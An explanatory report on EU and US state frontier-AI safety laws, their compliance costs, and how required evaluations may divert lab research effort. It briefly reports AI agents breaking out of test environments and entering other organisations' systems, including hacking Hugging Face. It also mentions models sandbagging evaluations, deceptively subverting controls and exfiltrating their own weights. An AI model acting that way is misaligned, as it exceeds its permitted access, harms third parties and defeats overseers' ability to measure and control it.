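# Mandated safety rules and the allocation of research effort at frontier AI labs

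## What the safety laws require and who does the work

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since August 2025 the European Union has required them to assess, limit and report the severe risks of those models, and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed similar laws. A mandate is a binding legal duty of this kind, rather than a policy a company writes for itself or a promise it makes to a government. Lab employees do the work a mandate requires, and many of them could otherwise be doing research. The effect on research therefore depends first on what the laws require and whose skills the work takes.

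A lab's staff fall roughly into five groups. Capability researchers try to make models able to do more. They design training runs, prepare data and carry out the later training stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Safety researchers try to make models less likely to cause harm, and their work ranges from open-ended questions, such as why a model deceives its overseers, to tests of a particular product. Security engineers protect the computers and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy. Policy and legal staff deal with governments and contracts, and product teams build what customers pay for. The divisions are not strict, and someone who fine-tunes a model to write better code can usually learn to fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests.

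These groups compete for specialist time, compute and calendar time, which together make up a lab's research effort. Few people can design a credible test of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Chips running safety tests can't train the next model at the same time. Each week between the end of training and the release is another week in which a rival may release first.

Regulators also draw on a small pool of specialists. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's detailed rules assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their opening statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of those rules. They also urged the EU to hire specialists away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done.

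### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure both digitally and physically, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of training compute. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff published by the evaluation organisation METR, a company above the threshold must comply unless it receives a waiver from the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models.

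The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines run to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expresses doubt that these fines will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

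The Act is vague about how companies should comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detail in a Safety and Security chapter of ten commitments. Companies must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. CSET and AI Frontiers both say that signing earns a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code is following the law. This may slightly overstate the benefit, since the drafters wrote that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

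OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025). Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's warning, in its guidelines, that non-signatories should expect more requests for information and for access to their models, so refusing to sign does not obviously save staff time.

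### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and stricter rules for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and secure their model weights. They have considerable freedom over what the framework says, but once it is public, they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it.

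SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Large developers must send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. AI Frontiers argues that the EU Code has a gap on internal use, because the AI Act regulates models placed on the market and a lab could keep its strongest model for its own research. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

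New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen treat it as quite similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and write more detailed frameworks. Both differences matter for workload. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI sees enough common ground among the three laws to ask Congress to adopt their core requirements and then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI's list of those requirements includes a yearly audit by an independent third party, but the list is its own proposal and not the wording of any statute.

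### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. In September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

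Two incidents made the requests more pressing. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to both companies. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen named closely match those of the August safety requests, so she may well have been describing the same letters.

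Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but held that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the official is right, the containment of every research test becomes a legal matter, which would affect a good deal of lab work. When Hardwareluxx published *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* in October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. Mätzler's analysis of 2 December still concerns the information requests.

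California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The four categories of reportable incident that Kodama and Chen list may explain why. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the fourth covers a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

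California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older law. He subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September and sued it on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That order could change how OpenAI tests its models far more than a $1 million fine would. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

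Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump in September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". Because the Accord is not a mandate, a lab that moves staff to honour it can move them back without penalty. A lab does break the law if it stops following a commitment that is still in its SB 53 framework. However, Trump had also issued an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, so a lab planning its staffing cannot be sure that the state duties will last in their present form.

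### One release under the Code

The Code is the most detailed of these rules. As an example of the work it requires for a single release, suppose a lab that has signed it is training a model more capable than any it has sold.

The lab must have a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document in which it sets its own risk limits, and must approve it at least two weeks before releasing a model. While the model is in development, staff run quick, often automated tests at points they set in advance, such as after a given amount of training compute.

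Staff then identify risks, including four they must consider for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen.

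Evaluation takes the most skilled labour. The lab must test the model with methods at least at the "state of the art", which the drafters defined as going beyond best practice. This includes elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Evaluators fine-tune the model, give it tools and adjust its prompts until they can match what a relevant attacker could get from it, and they must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The Code lists indicative qualifications for this work: a PhD or recognised publications, the design of a published and peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method, or three years of directly relevant work. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations and requires enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Staff use the results to estimate how probable and how severe each harm is.

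Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with comparable access and time. The lab can skip outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already completed the process.

Next, the lab compares its findings with the limits in its framework. Those limits must be measurable, be defined in terms of model capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The lab must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests. If a risk is unacceptable, the release stops. Staff then add mitigations, such as filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, or restricting access to vetted customers, and repeat the identification, analysis and decision steps. The Code doesn't limit the number of rounds, so the calendar time for this stage is the hardest to predict.

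The lab also names the attackers its security is intended to withstand. These must include outside groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and insiders, a category that covers the model itself if it tries to copy its own weights out. The listed measures include a registry of every copy of the weights, encryption in storage and transit, background checks, and a review of access rights at least every six months.

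A lab must give the AI Office access to a Model Report by the day it releases a model. In the report, the lab must argue that the remaining risks are acceptable and state what conditions would invalidate that argument. The report also contains all the relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and an outline of how the lab plans to develop the model over the next six months. A lab acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately. The lab normally updates the reports for its most capable models every six months.

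After release, the lab monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The lab then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days after that.

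Under the exemption for "similarly safe" models, a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model can skip the outside evaluation, while a real advance must go through the whole procedure. The heaviest required work therefore falls in the same weeks as the lab's most valuable releases, when product teams and capability researchers also want the engineers and chips it needs.

### Which duties draw on research skills

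Compliance work is the testing, documentation, reporting and security work that a lab does because a rule requires it. Only some of it needs people who could otherwise be doing research. The Code lists qualifications only for evaluators, so the other entries below are inferences from what each task involves.

| Duty | Where it applies | Main skills | Does research need them too? |
|---|---|---|---|
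| Risk scenarios and risk modelling | EU Code | Biosecurity, cyber and forecasting expertise | Partly; safety research more than capability research |
| Model evaluation and elicitation | EU Code; SB 53 through the lab's framework | Machine-learning engineering, fine-tuning, experimental design | Yes, both kinds of research |
| Safety mitigations | EU Code; SB 53 through the lab's framework | Fine-tuning, data filtering, training of classifiers | Yes, both kinds of research |
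| Security of model weights | EU Code; SB 53 through the lab's framework | Security and infrastructure engineering | Partly; training runs need the infrastructure engineers |
| Support for outside evaluators | EU Code | Engineering support, contracts | Partly |
| Writing and updating the framework | EU Code and all three state laws | Policy, law, risk management | Little, except for setting capability limits |
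| Model Report and records | EU Code | Technical writing, explanation of test results | Partly; researchers supply the results |
| Incident reporting | EU Code and all three state laws | Incident response, log analysis, law | Partly; root-cause analysis can need researchers |
| Oversight roles and whistleblower channels | EU Code; SB 53 (whistleblowers) | Law, audit, personnel | No |

The overlap is greatest in evaluation, elicitation and mitigation. These duties also have the most open-ended demand for labour, because the "state of the art" moves every time someone improves a method, and hiring more lawyers does not meet that demand. One way to satisfy the Code on oversight also requires a full-size lab to have at least one executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development.

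The laws set tasks and dates but no fixed share of staff, budget or compute, and they leave managers to decide where the labour comes from. The closest the Code comes to a quota is Measure 8.2, under which a lab's management oversees the allocation of people, money, information and compute "appropriate" to the risks. The glossary defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for the purpose. The 20 business days are an example. Kodama and Chen describe no such share in SB 53's provisions and mention none among the ways RAISE differs. The evidence for Illinois is indirect and weaker. OpenAI modelled its federal framework on all three state laws, and that framework contains no such share.

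### Two kinds of diversion

Managers can hire new people to do the work the laws require, although specialists are scarce and take time to train. Otherwise, they have to move someone from existing research. Diversion is the movement of research effort from one use to another because of a rule. It takes two forms, which have very different implications for safety.

One way labs can staff required safety work is to move people from capability research. For example, an engineer who has been raising a model's scores on programming tasks might join a team that trains it to refuse help with cyberattacks, because the lab cannot release the model until that risk is acceptable. The lab's progress in coding would slow a little and its safety work would grow. People who want AI development to go more slowly may see both effects as gains, while the lab's investors may not.

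The other form shifts effort from open-ended safety research to required compliance work. Suppose a researcher works on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and has spent months investigating whether those computations reveal deception. The Code permits interpretability as an aid to evaluation but does not require it. When a release approaches, she spends the 20 business days on tests for the Model Report because she meets the Code's qualifications for an evaluator, and then spends several more weeks on the next round. The lab has a better-tested product but one less line of research into an unsolved problem, and its capability work has continued throughout. If this happens often enough, the required work crowds out open-ended safety research.

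A count of "safety staff" would rise in the first case and stay the same in the second, so headcounts alone can miss the second kind of diversion. Labs were also testing their models before any law required it, and a mandate diverts effort only where it changes what a lab would otherwise have done. In July 2025 the change looked substantial. AI Frontiers noted that Anthropic's own policy did not address manipulation and that Meta's left out loss of control, and CSET judged the Code well ahead of industry practice. Where a lab had already planned the same tests, the Code adds mainly deadlines and paperwork, and the researcher in the example might have spent those weeks on evaluations without any law.

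## Estimates of what compliance costs

The number of researchers a law takes from other work depends on how much work it adds. Analysts and officials have estimated the added work for several of these laws, mostly before the final texts were written, and most of their figures are small compared with a frontier lab's budget. However, the figures mostly measure money or total hours, which don't show how much of the work falls on the few people who can do it.

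### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed of these estimates comes from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which The Future Society, a policy non-profit, published in December 2023 as EU negotiators approached their last round of talks on the AI Act. It put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment needed to build a general-purpose model. The document was partly advocacy, since it recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. Its figures come from public data, interviews with experts at labs and evaluation organisations, and self-described "back-of-the-envelope calculations".

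The Future Society estimated the cost of three items. For internal evaluation, it assumed that each model would need five extra full-time staff for three months: three operations or legal officers at €200,000 a year, and two research scientists or red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) at about €425,000. It lengthened the three months by a third for each tenfold increase in training compute. Its estimate for external evaluation covered outside experts at $3,000 a day, lab staff to support them, and the risk of failing and having to repeat the test, which rose from 10% for the smallest models to 90% for the largest. For documentation and quality management, it used a flat €360,000, based on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The Commission had calculated those costs for high-risk AI applications, not general-purpose models.

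Each compliance bill below is the sum of the three items. The last column compares it with the €41.4 million that The Future Society allowed for a year's labour on any model, half of OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance bill | Share of investment | Share of labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% | 2.0% |
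| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% | 2.5% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% | 3.4% |

The top of the much-quoted range, 1.34%, applies to models well below the 10^25 operations at which the EU's systemic-risk duties begin. For models those duties cover, the estimate is 0.42% or less. The bottom of the range, 0.07%, corresponds to the highest compliance cost in absolute terms. The percentage is small because investment grows 33-fold down the table while the cost of compliance grows by about 70%.

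The investment figures are also high because they include the full purchase price of the chips, which for GPT-4 meant 25,000 chips at an average of $12,500 each. The Future Society argued that leading labs have to buy their own chips, since cloud companies often lack large enough clusters. But a lab can use the same chips to train its next model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a figure of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The same compliance costs would be nearly 3% of that. For a model at 10^26 operations, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts training at around $100 million, which would raise the compliance share from 0.07% to about 1.5%.

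The labour column is more useful than either for a question about research staff. A percentage of total investment mostly compares compliance with hardware. Labour makes up only 2% of the investment in The Future Society's largest model, whereas *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) attributes a quarter to a half of development cost to research staff.

The Future Society also based its cost estimate on a provision that never took effect, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of June 2023. This was the most demanding text then under negotiation, so it was reasonable at the time to present the result as an upper bound. The Code of Practice has since added detailed duties on elicitation, security and incident reporting that the estimate does not cover, so it may now be too low.

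### Later and official figures

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much larger estimate, made by Laurer and colleagues in 2021, that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats the 17% and adds that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. The 17% estimate predates the Parliament's draft and was meant for an ordinary AI system. Applied to GPT-4, it would imply a compliance cost of about €78 million, roughly 75 times what The Future Society calculated from staff and fees.

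In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter, and estimated how much work this would take. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), companies would have had to disclose training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters, then answer questions about security and the results of their safety tests. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected, and thought there were between zero and 15 of them.

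The estimated 5,000 hours comes to 1,000 per company if the rules cover five companies, and 333, or about two months of one person's time, if they cover 15. Commentators usually use the lower figure, which is the minimum burden because 15 is the highest possible number of companies. The estimate also excludes the hours spent running safety tests, counting only the time spent on reporting, although companies would have had to report the tests' results.

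Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that compliance would take (*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, 2025). For the Commerce Department's rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. One of these estimates is below the official figure, one is close to it and one is far above it, so the results for this rule don't clearly support Rinehart's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate the burden. He also cites stronger evidence that official estimates are unreliable, a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which found large errors in both directions in official paperwork estimates.

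Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) then applied a similar method to the RAISE Act. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At 2,000 working hours a year, the highest estimate is 1.4 person-years, which is close to what The Future Society assumed for evaluating a single model. The agreement deserves little weight because the models' estimates weren't based on records of labs' compliance costs, and the June 2025 version of the bill included regular third-party audits and a ban on releasing "unreasonably" risky models. New York has since amended the law to match California's more closely, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

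Fiscal analyses of state bills focus on the state's own spending. For SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the Department of Justice to need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, to handle reports and enforce the law. It gave no figure for developers' costs. The estimate used the July text of the bill; according to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments in September sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure on frontier AI and noted that companies might change their research, development or investment decisions in response, but it called the effect uncertain and did not estimate it.

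Unlike the other two states' laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, starting in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a significant new obligation". The Future Society's range of €101,000 to €410,000 for an external evaluation gives a rough sense of scale, although it covers tests of one model, not an audit of a company.

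Complying with the California, New York and Illinois laws should cost a lab less than three times as much as complying with one, because much of the work for one state should serve the others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that California's and New York's laws cover the same developers with only minor qualifications.

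### A small share of staff can be a large share of specialists

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, including 100 safety specialists, and releases five models a year. Both headcounts are assumed, not taken from a particular lab. If compliance takes five staff three months per model, that is 1.25 person-years per model, or 6.25 a year. This is about 0.2% of the lab's total staff time, but about 6% of the safety specialists' time if they do all the work.

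Three of the five people in The Future Society's estimate are operations or legal officers, whom a lab can hire without drawing on its research staff. The two technical staff account for 2.5 person-years, but that figure is for the smallest models. Under The Future Society's own assumptions, the evaluation at 10^26 operations takes more than five months and outside evaluators need technical support, which raises the specialists' share back to almost 6%.

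| Assumption (five releases a year) | Person-years | Share of 3,000 staff | Share of 100 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five staff for three months | 6.25 | 0.2% | 6% |
| Only the two technical staff | 2.5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Technical staff at 10^26 operations | 5.6 | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Ten times the first row | 62.5 | 2.1% | 62.5% |

The last row is a stress test that assumes ten times The Future Society's number. None of the estimates above supports a figure that high, but it is not absurd, since a lab that put a separate team of five on each of the four risks named in the EU Code would already need four times that number. At ten times, a release would occupy 50 people for three months. That is half the specialists, and two overlapping releases would take all of them. This would occupy about 2% of the lab's staff, but open-ended safety research would nearly stop during that time.

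The share of specialists' time lost depends on how many specialists a lab has and how often it needs to run a full evaluation. A lab with 500 specialists would lose about 1% of their time in the first case and 12.5% in the last. Five full evaluations a year is also a high figure, given the Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models.

### What the estimates leave out

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, divide the costs of regulation into administrative costs (paperwork), substantive costs (changing the product), and opportunity costs (what a firm would have gained by putting the same resources to their best use). The Commerce Department's estimate of hours covers only administrative costs. The Future Society's estimate adds the labour of testing, but not the cost of fixing the problems the tests find. None of the estimates above includes opportunity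 costs.

Delay is probably the largest cost these estimates omit. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports projections that a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. If a $1 billion model earns money for one year before a better one replaces it, each week of delay wastes about $19 million of the investment, more than ten times The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for its largest model. This calculation is crude, and the loss is a cost of the law only if the lab would otherwise have released the model sooner.

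The figures include only part of the cost of repeated testing. The Future Society allowed for a failed external evaluation but assumed that the second attempt always succeeds, and it left out the cost of retesting a model that a lab changes after release. It also left out the chips that evaluations run on, and it left out security engineering even though the draft it used required an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The figures also omit management attention, which is harder to price. Executives have to approve a framework, decide whether a risk is acceptable and answer a regulator's questions, usually around the time of a release.

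Counting work that a lab would have done anyway makes a cost estimate too high. The Future Society tried to exclude such work by defining its estimate of five staff as an addition to the red-teaming that labs already did, but it had no measurement of the difference. Rinehart asked only for the hours needed to comply, so his figures may include work already under way. The true number of extra staff could be close to zero at one lab and well above five at another.

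### The industry's case and the reply

Trade associations have criticized the reporting burden but given little detail about its size. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, told the Commerce Department that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no number of its own. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, objected to "significant operational burdens" from quarterly reports, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual ones. Rinehart found one dollar figure, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, from the head of a company that processes cryptocurrency payments. The top of that range is less than the cost of two research scientists in The Future Society's estimate.

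The stronger version of the industry's case concerns opportunity cost. The Cato Institute argues that a firm with a limited research budget can fund only so many projects, so the cost of a rule includes the projects the firm drops because of it. O'Keefe and Frazier add that these losses can outgrow the direct costs over time because growth compounds. This argument fits frontier labs well because their specialists are scarce.

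Critics also doubt that compliance work is useful. The investment firm a16z says in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that proposals in states such as California and New York require costly processes that "don't meaningfully improve safety" and burden small developers. The complaint about small developers has little force against the enacted laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. The complaint about safety matters more, because a required test that reveals nothing wastes a specialist's time.

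Supporters reply that the laws require little new. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would require few changes from most AI companies and remove the incentive to cut corners. Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that developers' willingness to sign the EU Code showed that such rules are workable. An analysis by the California Legislature calls SB 53 "extremely light-touch". OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, including its audit requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

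This is a good answer to the claim that labs can't afford to comply. It is much less informative about whether compliance diverts research effort, because a company can sign a code at little expense and still have its safety researchers do the compliance work instead of research. Bores's argument also implies that the cost will vary. The law changes little while labs test thoroughly by choice, and adds costs only when competition would otherwise have led them to stop doing so.

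O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the regulation debate, expect compliance costs to fall as AI systems take over the work. They list red-teaming, safety evaluations and parts of interpretability, as well as paperwork, among the tasks AI could automate. They propose laws that take effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a set cost. This automation would relieve the specialists most, but a lab that uses one of its own models as the evaluator still needs someone qualified to check that model's work.

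## What labs disclose about how they divide research

Losing a few person-years to required testing matters more at a lab that does little safety research. Labs publish little about how much they do. Anthropic has released the most, partly by choice and partly because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. The figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come mainly from outsiders, who have estimated OpenAI's spending on compute and counted both companies' publications. None of these figures separates compliance work from other safety research.

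### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggested three sets of measurements that frontier labs could publish: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the actions of AI agents are overseen, and how a lab allocates compute. Anthropic also gave its own current values. In a sample week, safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July.

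The result depends on how Anthropic classified its work. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called the 6% figure conservative. Some work the laws require could fall into this mixed group. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. If a law led Anthropic to do more of this training, its published safety share could go down.

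The sorting was also rough. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the estimate in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) to calibrate a model of how labs should divide their chips, but notes that it relies on "best-effort labels" for a single week. That week may not have been typical, because it fell in the same month as the Hugging Face attack and less than three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

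The safety share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out, so it must have been below 6% for the rest of Anthropic's research. Large training runs may explain the gap, since they use many chips for capability work under human direction, but this is a guess.

Compute is only part of research effort. Anthropic acknowledged that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Much compliance work does too. If a lab took ten interpretability researchers off their projects to write scenarios and reports for the EU, its safety compute might fall slightly or not at all, but it would lose a considerable amount of research.

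### What the share prospectus adds

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document US law requires before a public share sale. Gan calculates from the financial statements in it that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. The minimum for 2025 was 62%.

"Everything else" covers capability research, safety research, the company's own use of its models, and people who use Claude for free. The 73% is therefore not the share that goes to research, let alone to safety. In Gan's model, it is still a reason to take extra compute for safety from capability research before taking it from customers.

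Combining the two disclosures gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute for safety work. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If all of the 73% had been research, and if the July week had been typical, safety work would have used about $390 million of compute in six months. The 73% also includes free users, so the real figure may be well below that. Even a tenth of it would be far more than the €1.4 million that The Future Society estimated for complying with the rules on one very large model, and doubling that compliance cost would make no noticeable difference to the compute accounts.

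The registration statement also helps to explain why Anthropic's accounts show no obvious safety budget that a law could divert. Gan quotes its description of the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", which Anthropic plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's supply. When compute is short, an extra round of required evaluations has to displace other work, but the accounts don't show whether that work was a customer's request, a capability experiment or a safety experiment.

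Epoch AI's estimates of research spending are similarly limited because they include some safety work but do not show how much. According to Gan's summary, research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic's figure is consistent with the minimum of 62% from its accounts, which also includes free users.

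### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known numerical promise about safety compute in July 2023, before any of these laws applied. It pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The promise is smaller than it sounds because "secured to date" limits it to a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, and labs' total compute has grown very quickly since. If a lab's compute doubles every year and it keeps reserving the same quantity for alignment, the reserved share falls from 20% to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. The lab could keep this promise in full and still devote a smaller share to safety than the 6% Anthropic reported.

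In May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. His account suggests that the allocation did not work as intended, though he gave no figure to compare with the 20%.

The pledge is useful mainly as a warning that a percentage in any later promise or disclosure of this kind means little until the lab says what it is a percentage of, what period it covers, and who checks it.

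### Staff and release dates

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its registration statement, as cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That total includes sales, legal and security staff. The 6.25 person-years per year in the earlier example would be about 0.1% of a workforce that size.

How many of the 5,300 could run a credible evaluation matters more than the total, which doesn't show this. A published headcount of safety specialists would be a better guide to the likely loss of research than another estimate of compliance costs.

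Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of research effort because AI now does much of the work. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes the tasks Claude leads as ones where it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI does at least large chunks of the work under close direction on more than 90% of Anthropic's research. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform, or nearly six for every employee. If a researcher moves to compliance work because of a law, agents may therefore continue part of her old project, but she may have been the only person able to tell whether their results were right.

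Calendar time is the third part of research effort, and Anthropic discloses no numbers for it that would allow a comparison. Gan reports that Anthropic said in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. The EU Code, Anthropic's own policy or both could have caused such delays. Measuring how much of the delay a law caused would require knowing when each model was otherwise ready and why the company held it back.

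### Counting publications

Publications are the only source covering several labs over several years. In January 2026, for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to a language model, Gemini Flash 3, and asked it to estimate the probability that each item concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted items with a safety probability above one half as safety, then fitted a separate curve for each company to estimate how the safety share had changed over time.

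OpenAI's share rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell, which Finke calls the biggest surprise in the data.

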